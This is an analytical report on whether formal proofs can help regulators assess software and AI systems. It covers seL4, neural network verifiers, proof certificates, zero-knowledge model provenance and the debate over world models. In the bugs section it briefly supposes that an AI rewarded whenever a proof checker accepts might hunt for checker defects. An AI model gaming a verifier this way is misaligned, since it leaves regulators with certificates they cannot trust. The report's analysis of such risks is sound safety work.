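Further proofs can make review easier. The team later proved that seL4 enforces its rules about which program may change which data. This took only 7.4 person-months because the earlier proof let them reason about the specification instead of the code. Such a theorem is much closer to what a regulator cares about than a description of every operation. A similar proof that seL4 keeps programs from reading each other's secrets took 40.7 person-months. It also revealed channels that could leak information unless the installer configures the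 system to close them. The theorem lists the required configuration as assumptions, so somebody has to check each installation against them.

### Is proof cheaper than ordinary certification?

The seL4 team argues that its method costs less than the conventional way of making highly trustworthy software. It compares seL4 with software certified under the Common Criteria, an international security standard for computer products. An industry rule of thumb puts the cost of the standard's second-highest level at $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million for a kernel of this size. At $362 per line, seL4 cost a little over a third of that, with stronger evidence than even the highest level requires. In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (2014), Potts, Bourquin and colleagues add $78 per line for the security proofs, which keeps the total under half the rule-of-thumb cost. Several of them worked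 for General Dynamics, which planned to sell products based on seL4.

The $1,000 figure is a rule of thumb that nobody measured on a comparable kernel. The paper that first reported the seL4 proof misprinted it as $10,000. Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair", because certification involves more than verification and focuses on security rather than general correctness. The seL4 figure also includes no fee for an independent evaluator. The comparison makes it plausible that proof can compete with other expensive ways of gaining assurance, but it doesn't establish how much proof would save.

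The team also claims that verified software takes only about twice as much work as ordinary software. It compares the eight person-years it expects to need for another verified kernel with four for an unverified one, an estimate from a program that predicts effort from the number of lines of code. The ratio depends heavily on this baseline. The team's own kernel took 2.2 person-years to build, and eight is 3.6 times that. Another group with experience of such kernels needed about six person-years to build one without any proof, and eight is about 1.3 times that.

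### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

People often summarise such projects by dividing lines of proof by lines of code, a ratio that Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, calls meaningless in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). seL4 needed about 20 lines of proof per line of code, while some later systems needed between 5 and 10, which makes verification look much less laborious than it used to be.

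He explains why with a program that sorts a list of numbers. A specification could require that the output has the same length as the input and is in increasing order. A program that returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, whatever numbers it is given, satisfies this. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules that program out, but still allows a program that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A complete specification must also require that each number occurs equally often in both lists. Each addition makes the proof longer while the code stays the same. A low ratio may therefore mean that the tools are good or that the team proved very little.

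The length of the specification is a better guide to the size of the proof. Heiser cites research showing that proof size grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved, so a specification twice as long needs about four times as much proof. He finds this intuitive, since each additional piece of state can interact with all the others. If the relationship holds, dividing a system into ten independent parts would cut the total proof to about a tenth. Heiser doubts that this would help with seL4, because nearly everything in it depends on everything else, and he warns that the data come from only a handful of systems.

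If a regulator asks for a fuller specification, the developer's proof work may therefore grow much faster than the regulator's review work. This gives the developer a reason to offer a narrow theorem.

### What happens when the code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. Small local improvements to seL4 took about a day to write and two or three days to verify. A new operation that combined existing ones took one day to write, and updating the proof took less than a week. But when the team changed how programs reply to messages, it modified less than 5% of the code and spent about a person-year repairing the proof, or 17% of the original effort, because the change broke invariants that much of the kernel relied on.

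Moving the kernel to new hardware has a similar effect. *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs* (Klein, 2023) reports that six of the 32 supported hardware platforms had verifiable versions. Updating the proof for another platform took a few days to a few weeks, and the scarcity of experts limited how many platforms the team could maintain. Rechecking the proof was a minor part of the work, but it still took over six hours each time. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of how people build verified software, reports that rechecking a large project after a change can take from tens of minutes to several days of machine time. Some tools shorten this by rerunning only the proofs that the change affects.

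A regulator could demand a new certificate for every version and check each one with almost no effort. The developer would have to do the proof work, and the amount would depend more on how many invariants a change broke than on how much code it changed. A company that updates its product weekly would need either a very stable verified component or a way to repair proofs with much less work.

### A proof that took longer to check than to find

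The computer proof that settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem takes a lot of computation to check. The problem asks whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible once 7,825 is included.

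A colouring of the first 7,824 numbers is easy to check. To show that none exists for 7,825, the computer had to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings. It split them into about a million cases and derived a contradiction in each. This took about 35,000 hours of processor time, and verifying the result took about 16,000, almost half as much. Because the work divides easily among processors, a supercomputer finished all of it in about two days.

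In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), another group repeated the exercise with a formally verified checker. Solving took 508 processor-days. Converting the output into a more detailed format took another 871 and produced a 389-terabyte proof. Checking that proof took 2,608 processor-days, over five times as long as solving. Checking was slower partly because the solver was written for speed, while most of the checker's code was generated automatically from its formal proof.

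The seL4 theorem takes 4,900 lines to state and hours to check. Heule, Kullmann and Marek's Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem can be stated in two sentences, but its proof took years of processor time to check. Case-by-case proofs about neural networks are likely to be similar, with short statements and long checks. A shorter proof would take less processor time to check, but Heule, Kullmann and Marek didn't know whether their theorem has one that a person could read.

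### AI and the cost of proving

All the proving costs for seL4 are for people writing proofs by hand. AI systems can now do much of this work.

The most systematic measurements come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tested nine language models. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. In an easier test, DafnyBench, the model receives 782 finished programs and only has to restore missing proof hints. The programs are written in Dafny, a language whose tools try to complete proofs automatically. The best model solved 89.2% of them, compared with about 68% for the best model in the original study a year earlier. The often-quoted 96% comes from the share of programs that at least one of the nine models solved, which was 96.8%.

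Writing code and proof together was harder, and success rates varied widely by language: 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where proofs must spell out much more of the argument. The sets of tasks differed between languages, so part of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. But on one collection of 157 tasks, at least one model succeeded on 87.3% in Dafny and only 46.8% in Verus. Adding an English description did not help, as one would expect if the formal specification already contained everything the model needed.

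These tasks are much smaller than an operating-system kernel. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis whose author contributed to the new DafnyBench results, points out that the test covers only local repairs to proofs. It doesn't test whether a model can fix a bad specification or work within a large existing project. The figures are also for models from 2025. Alastair Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, had moved from formal verification to testing because proofs took too much work. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), he describes the models of late 2025 as a step change. With their help, he used Lean for the first time and quickly completed a sizeable proof about random test generation and Turing machines.

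Mathematicians have had similar results on a larger scale. In January 2024, Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich began writing a Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out. After eighteen months, the project's volunteers had reached intermediate results. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. announced that its AI system Gauss had finished the proof in three weeks, producing about 25,000 lines of Lean. People had supplied an outline of the argument and expert guidance. The company said it ran thousands of AI agents at once, each with its own copy of Lean, so the three weeks involved a very large amount of computing.

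An AI searching for a proof runs the checker many times, so slow checking also slows the search. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), which uses AI to generate proofs for seL4, reports that a single step in one part of the project takes more than a minute to process. Trying a thousand candidates for that step, one after another, would take about 17 hours, but a regulator has to check only the final proof.

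Donaldson thinks AI will help less with methods that search every state of a system automatically, because a language model can't reduce the number of states. He is more hopeful about using AI to repair proofs after code changes, which would reduce the effort that seL4's developers found so troublesome. His new project, Keystone, will use AI to build verified software for running language models. This software has an unusually clear specification, because the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words are a fixed mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. A proof would show that the software computes this function correctly, but not that the function is safe.

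If AI cut the 11 person-years of seL4-specific proof by a factor of ten, proving would take half as much work as building. A regulator would still need as long to read the specification, so review would be a much larger share of the remaining work. Donaldson advises special care when AI writes both the specification and the proof, and recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them.

### Bugs in verified systems

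In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and three co-authors looked for bugs in three systems that coordinate data across several computers and came with machine-checked proofs. By testing the systems and reading their code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk or the operating system. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most of the violated assumptions concerned a small part of the trusted base, where verified and unverified code meet, and a testing toolkit aimed there could detect 13 of the 16 automatically. This is encouraging for a regulator with few staff, because it suggests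 checking that code first and that ordinary testing works well there.

Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested several C compilers with randomly generated programs in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They found some bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. In about six processor-years of testing, they found no case where its verified parts produced wrong code, while every other compiler they tested had such errors.

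Proof checkers also have defects. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle, which checked the seL4 proof, accepted certain circular definitions that let users prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. The developers changed Isabelle to reject them. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, which checked CompCert's proof.

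Larger verification tools are more exposed to bugs, because users have to trust far more code. Donaldson and his collaborators tested commercial tools that check whether two hardware designs are equivalent, which chip makers rely on to approve designs for production. They generated a complicated design that they knew always produces a particular value, say 5. If the tool wrongly reported a different value, say 7, they asked it to prove that the design always produces 7. Sometimes it certified this false claim.

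Donaldson doubts that bugs like these pose much danger in practice, which seems reasonable for small proof checkers. An honest developer would have to hit the defect by accident, in a way that happened to hide a real fault. Klein and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely for seL4, and note that anyone who is worried could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines. A regulator has more reason to worry, since a developer under commercial pressure, or an AI rewarded whenever the checker accepts, may search for such a defect. Running two checkers written by different people would take little extra work, and an attacker would need a flaw in both.

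A second checker does not help with mistakes in specifications. In one of the three that Fonseca and his co-authors found, the specification left out part of the guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once. As with Heiser's sorting program, the proof was valid, but it didn't rule out behaviour that users would have considered a failure.

### The HACMS helicopter

The best-known test of whether verified software withstands attack was the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which the US military research agency DARPA started in 2012. One of its projects used seL4 in a small quadcopter and in Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Before the work began, professional attackers could take over the aircraft's systems. The engineers then rebuilt the critical parts, using seL4 to separate them from ordinary software such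 as the camera program.

In 2015, DARPA gave the attackers six weeks with the helicopter, access to its source code, and control from the start of the unverified part that ran the camera. They could crash that part, but they couldn't break out of it or interfere with the flight controls. The engineers relied on the kernel to confine the software they hadn't verified, much as the pump's limiter makes it unnecessary to prove anything about the neural network.

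The result is good evidence that this kind of structure can work outside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about the proofs, because the engineers changed the architecture and verified parts of the software at the same time, and nobody attacked a version with the same architecture and an unverified kernel. The test was also limited to one group of attackers over six weeks. The proof covers attacks they didn't think of, but only those that go through the verified code.

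## Experiments with formal claims about neural networks

The HACMS engineers could leave the camera program unverified because the kernel kept it away from the flight controls. Isolation doesn't help when the network's answer causes the harm, for example when it classifies a scan that shows a tumour as healthy. The developer would have to prove something about the network itself. Neural network verifiers are programs that search for such proofs, and researchers have compared them every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP.

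### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a trained network Φ, a set of inputs X and a description of the set of bad outputs S, and tries to show that Φ(x) ∉ S for every x ∈ X. This notation comes from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

For an image classifier, X usually contains every image that differs from one particular photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and S contains every output that gives a different label. A proof shows that changes of this size can't alter the label, a property called local robustness. The proof applies only to images close to that photograph, and it doesn't show that the original label was correct.

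Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs. The first computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output y is their sum. The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5.

1. **Bound.** The verifier calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer. Each ReLU returns a number between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't settle the claim.
2. **Split.** The verifier picks a ReLU that could be either active or inactive and treats the two cases separately. If x is positive, the first ReLU returns x and the second returns 0, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, they swap roles and y is again at most 1.
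3. **Repeat.** Both cases are now settled. In a larger network some would still be undecided, and the verifier would go on bounding and splitting until it had settled them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

The range in the first step was too wide because the calculation treated the two ReLUs as independent, although they can't both be large for the same x. Better verifiers bound each unit by a linear function of the input. Here max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the claim without a split. Many tools for large networks rely on such bounds and stop splitting early, so they can fail to prove a true claim, though they should never accept a false one.

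### Results from 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven teams and 24 benchmarks. The tools ran on rented machines of similar cost, most with a single graphics processor. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

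| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time per question | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
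| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The sentence classifiers have very few parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These classifiers account for almost a third of the questions, so the 94% mostly reflects small networks. They are also only part of a larger system. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers a box around the lists for known rewordings of that sentence. The proof applies to a new rewording only if its list falls inside the box.

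Some of the other questions are also very narrow. One benchmark tests whether a robot's classifier gives the same label when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. The competition report describes a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. It labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% were correctly labelled and robust. A network of the same design trained for changes four times as large labelled 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were proven correct and robust. Making the first network wider raised its accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the proven share to 60.3%, and more than doubled the number of images for which verification exceeded the 1,000-second limit.

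The largest network in the competition is tiny compared with the models that governments worry about. OpenAI's 2020 paper reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, almost 1,300 times as many as VGGNet-16. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 does not give a parameter count.

Factors other than size also make networks hard to verify. The vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier, but the winner still settled only 62% of the questions about them. The contrast with VGGNet-16 is partly due to the choice of questions, because the transformer benchmark excludes those that a basic method could settle, while some of the VGGNet-16 questions allow only one pixel to change.

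Language models are transformers too. One version of GPT-2 (2019) has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGGNet-16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) derives guaranteed bounds on how attention behaves in that version's first two layers under small changes to particular inputs, but it does not bound what the model writes.

A regulator would want to know about much more than inputs close to a single photograph, for example whether any prompt can make a model explain how to build a weapon. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) says that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try all of them. It concludes that verification is practical only for sets of prompts with a compact description, such as those that follow a fixed grammar. Developers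 could instead build in a limit on how quickly outputs change with inputs, but the paper argues that this would make attention less sharp, and transformers need sharp attention for exact tasks.

### Proofs that nobody has checked

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but VNN-COMP accepts a verifier's report that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

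This is a weak test, as the results of a tool called SobolBox illustrate. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if the outputs it found rule out a violation. Its developer states that such answers are unsound, meaning they prove nothing. The organisers still accepted 204 of them and penalised only two of the tool's answers. SobolBox got full marks on a benchmark about steering an aircraft along a taxiway.

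Another tool, ACT, reported that the property held in all 200 questions about the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. ACT may have a better method or a bug. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most questions that had one, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound verifiers.

Rounding makes the answers even harder to interpret, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the deployed network runs on a computer that rounds. In a cruise-control benchmark with 50 questions, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and a tool called Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples. Those add up to 51 answers, so the two tools must have contradicted each other at least once, yet neither lost any points. A new rule probably explains this. If a counterexample's output misses the bad region by no more than one ten-thousandth,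 the organisers give the tool full credit but don't count the counterexample as refuting another tool's proof.

Vibecheck came second overall, settling 3,108 questions with no penalties. Its two developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, which is more evidence that AI is reducing the work needed to prove claims. But a regulator who relied on Vibecheck's record would be accepting a behavioural claim about the verifier, much like the pump maker's report of a run without overdoses.

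### Marabou's proof certificates

The organisers of VNN-COMP hope to eventually require proof certificates. The alternative is to verify the verifier itself, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as nearly infeasible for a mature tool, because such tools are large and complicated.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added certificates to the Marabou verifier. The certificate is a tree that records the search. Each branching point splits one ReLU into its active and inactive cases, and each leaf contains a few numbers that show why its case is impossible.

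The paper works through an example in which x₁ lies between 2 and 3, x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and a ReLU receives b = x₁ − x₂. One leaf covers the case where the ReLU is inactive, so b is at most 0. The checker multiplies the equation x₁ − x₂ − b = 0 by −1, as the certificate specifies, and gets −x₁ + x₂ + b = 0. The left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so it can't equal 0, and the case is impossible. Checking this leaf takes only addition and multiplication. The checker also confirms that the tree starts from the right question, that every split covers both states of the ReLU, and that any intermediate results follow from an agreed list of rules.

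Isac and colleagues tried this on 45 of the collision-avoidance networks, checking four properties on each. Marabou reported that the property held in 113 of the 180 cases, and the certificates for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 each. Recording the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average. The researchers had switched off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce proofs of their steps, and the 5.7% doesn't include any slowdown from that.

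Checking took about a third as long as solving. This ratio is unsurprising for a case-by-case proof and close to that of the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. A regulator would save some computing time but would mainly benefit from no longer having to trust Marabou.

In the experiment, the checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 of the 113 proofs. A slower, more exact program then confirmed that all 77 cases were impossible, so Marabou's conclusions were right even though some of its proof steps were wrong. The slower program took less than 20 seconds per case.

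Marabou's own checker has weaknesses too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that it is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic, so anyone relying on it must trust that rounding errors have not affected its results. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement that has itself been proved correct. According to *PICID* (2025), the only known formally verified checker for such proofs lacks basic optimisations, which restricts it to small networks. PICID instead translates the proofs into a standard format that existing checkers can read.

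Certificates grow with the number of splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that recording a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. Researchers have started looking for ways to shrink certificates, for example in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025). The networks in Isac and colleagues' experiment were about ten thousand times smaller than VGGNet-16.

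### Learned certificates for controllers

A robustness proof covers one answer at a time, but the controller of a drone or car produces many answers a second. Engineers can prove that such a system stays stable by finding a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to every state of the system. V falls as the system runs, like the height of a ball rolling down a bowl. Lyapunov functions are hard to find by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as one and then test whether it is valid.

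For a drone that should hover at one point, the verifier has to confirm two conditions:

- V is zero at the hovering point and positive everywhere else in the region.
- From every other state in the region, V is lower after the controller's next move.

The region consists of all states where V is below some level c. A drone that starts inside can't leave, because V would have to rise. The test checks only one step ahead, but the result holds for flights of any length.

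VNN-COMP includes 80 questions of this type about a drone that moves in two dimensions, each covering a band of states between two values of V. With about half a minute per question, the two best tools proved the claim in 68 cases and found counterexamples in the other 12. No other tool proved any. To keep the problem manageable, the designers replaced the equations of flight with a world model, a small network trained to imitate them. If it imitates them poorly, the real drone might drift away despite the proof.

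A related benchmark, Cersyve, tests safety rather than stability. Each learned function marks a set of states as safe, and the verifier checks that no marked state breaks the safety rule and that the controller never moves the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. If both conditions hold, a system that starts in a marked state will never break the rule. Six of the twelve functions passed and six failed. The networks had between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and controlled systems described by two to six numbers.

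These functions let a regulator avoid following the system through all its possible futures. They are sometimes called certificates, but they differ from Marabou's proof certificates. A regulator who received such a function would still have to run a full verifier over every state, or ask for a proof tree as well.

### Does understanding a network make the proof cheaper?

The verifiers in the competition start from a network's weights and architecture, with no explanation of how the network solves its task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to provide one by working out the algorithm a trained network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge shortens proofs.

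The experiment used 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, trained to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of the inputs.

Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the networks pay far more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to most. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. This pattern suggested shortcuts for checking the networks. Any sequence of four numbers has simplified versions that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others. The researchers proved that if a network of this design is right on all the simplified versions, it is also right on the original. The computer therefore has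 to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. More aggressive shortcuts treat many small numbers as a group and assume the worst case for its members.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check simplified sequences | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use nearly everything known about the network | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

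The first shortcut cuts the compute needed to run the proof by a factor of four million and weakens the bound by less than five percentage points. A further 16-fold cut weakens it by another 25 points. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks whose weights fitted the simple description more closely. An accurate explanation of how a network works can therefore make a proof about it far shorter.

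The difficulty is that a proof has to assume that every part of the network left unexplained does as much damage as it can. One important table of attention scores comes from multiplying four matrices. Replacing the finished table with a simple approximation causes only a small error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the four errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors in a network don't build up, which would be a serious problem for networks with dozens of layers.

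The operation counts measure checking cost. They exclude the work of reverse-engineering the network and proving that the shortcuts were valid, which belongs to proving cost. That proof applies to every network of the same design, so Gross and colleagues could use it on all 151. A regulator could likewise review the proof once and then run the calculation, which takes little compute, for each new network.

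However, a bound on average accuracy would satisfy few regulators. A model with 99.92% accuracy still gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong, and those could include the inputs that matter most.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use the method, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It presents the method as useful mainly for grading explanations, since a better explanation yields a tighter bound or a shorter proof. This may be the method's more practical use. The original transformers lacked the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that sit between the attention layers of ordinary language models, and Gross and colleagues left MLPs for future work.

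### Proving which model produced an output

A regulator that has approved a model also needs to know whether the company is still running it or has quietly switched to a cheaper or newer one, and cryptographers have made more progress on this question. The company may be unwilling to hand over the weights, because they are its most valuable secret.

The company can first publish a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. In practice, no one could find a different set of weights that gives the same code. With each answer, the company then sends a proof that a model with the committed weights produced this output from this input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the regulator learns nothing else about the weights.

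*NanoZK* (2026) does this for language models, with a separate proof for each layer. Checking an MLP layer takes about 22 milliseconds, and checking an attention layer takes between 13 milliseconds and 3.4 seconds, depending on its width. For a model with twelve layers and a width of up to 256, checking every layer took 41 seconds, or four seconds when twelve checks ran at once. At GPT-2's width of 768, the projected time is about six minutes, or 30 seconds in parallel.

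An ordinary laptop can run GPT-2 in well under a second. A regulator that had the weights could therefore repeat the calculation much faster than check the proof. The proof is useful only because it lets the company keep the weights secret.

These proofs handle addition and multiplication easily, but not the curved functions inside a neural network, so engineers approximate those functions. A crude approximation produces a valid proof about a worse model. In NanoZK's tests, a standard polynomial approximation more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Looking up the values in tables instead did not measurably change perplexity. Other systems that tune their polynomials carefully lose between 0.05% and 0.5%.

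A company could in principle use the same method to prove that a particular training procedure, applied to a committed set of data, produced the committed weights. This is a larger task because it covers every update to the weights rather than one pass through the finished model. The proof could show that the company used the approved data and didn't skip a safety step, but not that the safety step worked.

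Both kinds of proof establish that the regulator is dealing with the right system. They would partly answer the question Ammann left open, whether a proof concerns the system in use. For the pump, such a proof would show that the approved network requested tonight's dose, but not that the dose was correct.

### Rules published by an authority

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the content of each answer instead of its origin. In this scheme, called proof-carrying output, a named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate. An AI system's output y complies for signed inputs x if and only if φ(x, y) = 1. The system must supply a proof of compliance with its answer, and an independent program checks the proof before anyone acts on the answer.

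Avni and colleagues built three examples, which cover tax calculation, whether a self-driving car follows its rules, and the transparency of recommendations. In the tax example, a tax authority would publish the tax rules in a formal language. An AI system would then read a person's signed documents and return the amount due, with a proof that the amount follows from those documents.

Before acting on the answer, the user records a commitment on a ledger that nobody can edit later. The commitment covers the question, the rule, the output, the proof, the time and the version of the checker, but keeps these details hidden until an audit. An auditor can then confirm that the proof existed before the decision, and the user can't substitute a better one afterwards. Avni and colleagues regard this record as their main contribution to security.

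The arrangement resembles the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues, with the authority's rule defining a correct answer. The AI system can again be of any size, so none of the limits on neural network verifiers apply, but an authority has to be able to write the rule. That is realistic for tax, where legislators have already written much of it, and it would be easy for the pump's maximum dose.

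Avni and colleagues do not address whether the signed inputs are true or whether the rule is the right one. They also exclude free-form text, which is most of what people ask of a language model. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the authority would have to define harmful advice precisely enough for a computer to recognise it.

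## What a valid proof leaves for the regulator to judge

A tax authority can write its rule as code because everything the rule mentions is in the taxpayer's documents. But most of the harm regulators worry about happens outside the computer, in hospital wards, on roads or in power grids. To prove anything about those places, a developer needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how they behave, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can write one that is good enough.

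### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can't give strong guarantees about physical machines. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used the verification tool PropCheck to show that bugs in its software would not make the lander fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or the effects of a broken transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

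He adds that no engineered system comes with a proof of what it will do once deployed. A proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were practical, someone would probably be selling drones with them.

Steve Omohundro answers objections of this kind in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He says that engineers in every field already simplify the world until they can calculate with it, and that chip designers follow rules that strongly guarantee how their chips will behave. He wants people to design new systems with a proof in mind.

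The lack of precedents does show that such proofs have been too hard or too expensive so far. AI is already removing the labour of proving, but better provers will help little if the obstacle was the lack of a good model of the drone's surroundings. Dickson thinks it was, and doubts that AI will help enough with modelling before superintelligent systems exist, which he considers too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write models, much as they already help programmers, and expects people to still read the result.

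Dickson says that Dalrymple and colleagues hope for a proof that a DNA synthesis machine keeps the risk of harm from any given sequence below a set bound. He thinks this would require simulating a virus inside a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body's starting state would also be a huge task. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping a millionth of a brain and had 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

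Omohundro says he never proposed a program that judges which DNA is safe for people. A biosafety board, for example, would draw up a whitelist W of permitted sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it makes nothing else. The specification is that every sequence the machine makes belongs to W, which is as simple as the pump's f(r) ≤ L and involves no biology. The board would have to make the biological judgments about every sequence, including whether a customer could join several permitted pieces into something it would have refused.

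Ammann defends a more ambitious version. To guarantee that a virus won't infect people, she says, it is enough to pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could let the virus in. This doesn't require simulating a whole body, because each model covers a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. A virus with 30 proteins and a list of 5,000 surface proteins would require 150,000 small models. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

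She calls this a sound overapproximation, which means the model covers everything that can happen and may also cover things that can't. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. It also doesn't need complete starting data, because it can use a range for any value nobody has measured. The limiter's proof works the same way, since it covers any request.

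It is hard to know that the model leaves nothing out. The virus test covers one route to harm, and Dickson had already named another, inserting a sequence directly into a person's cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A virus that kills only wheat would also pass the test. Ammann says her wider plan for biological defence, which builds on this test, is too hard for current technology.

Her example from engineering has a similar gap. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation and represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann concedes that nobody has certified how large the resulting error can be. She would add a runtime monitor, a program that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup when the two don't match.

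Dickson also accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can itself contain probabilities, and Ammann gives the example of a proof that some component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. This answers Dickson's objection as stated. But the 1% bound assumes the model is correct, so the chance that the model is wrong must be added to it.

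He expects any guarantees to hold only for short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees can be enough if a backup controller is ready. The main controller then needs only a proof that the backup could still bring the system to safety two steps from now. As soon as that proof fails, the backup takes over. This works for a factory robot that can simply stop. It is harder for a pump delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, because stopping the pump could also kill the patient.

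In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification but that many papers claim too much for it. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for guarantees on powerful AI to argue that it is important. He also thinks runtime monitoring, which he favours, would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

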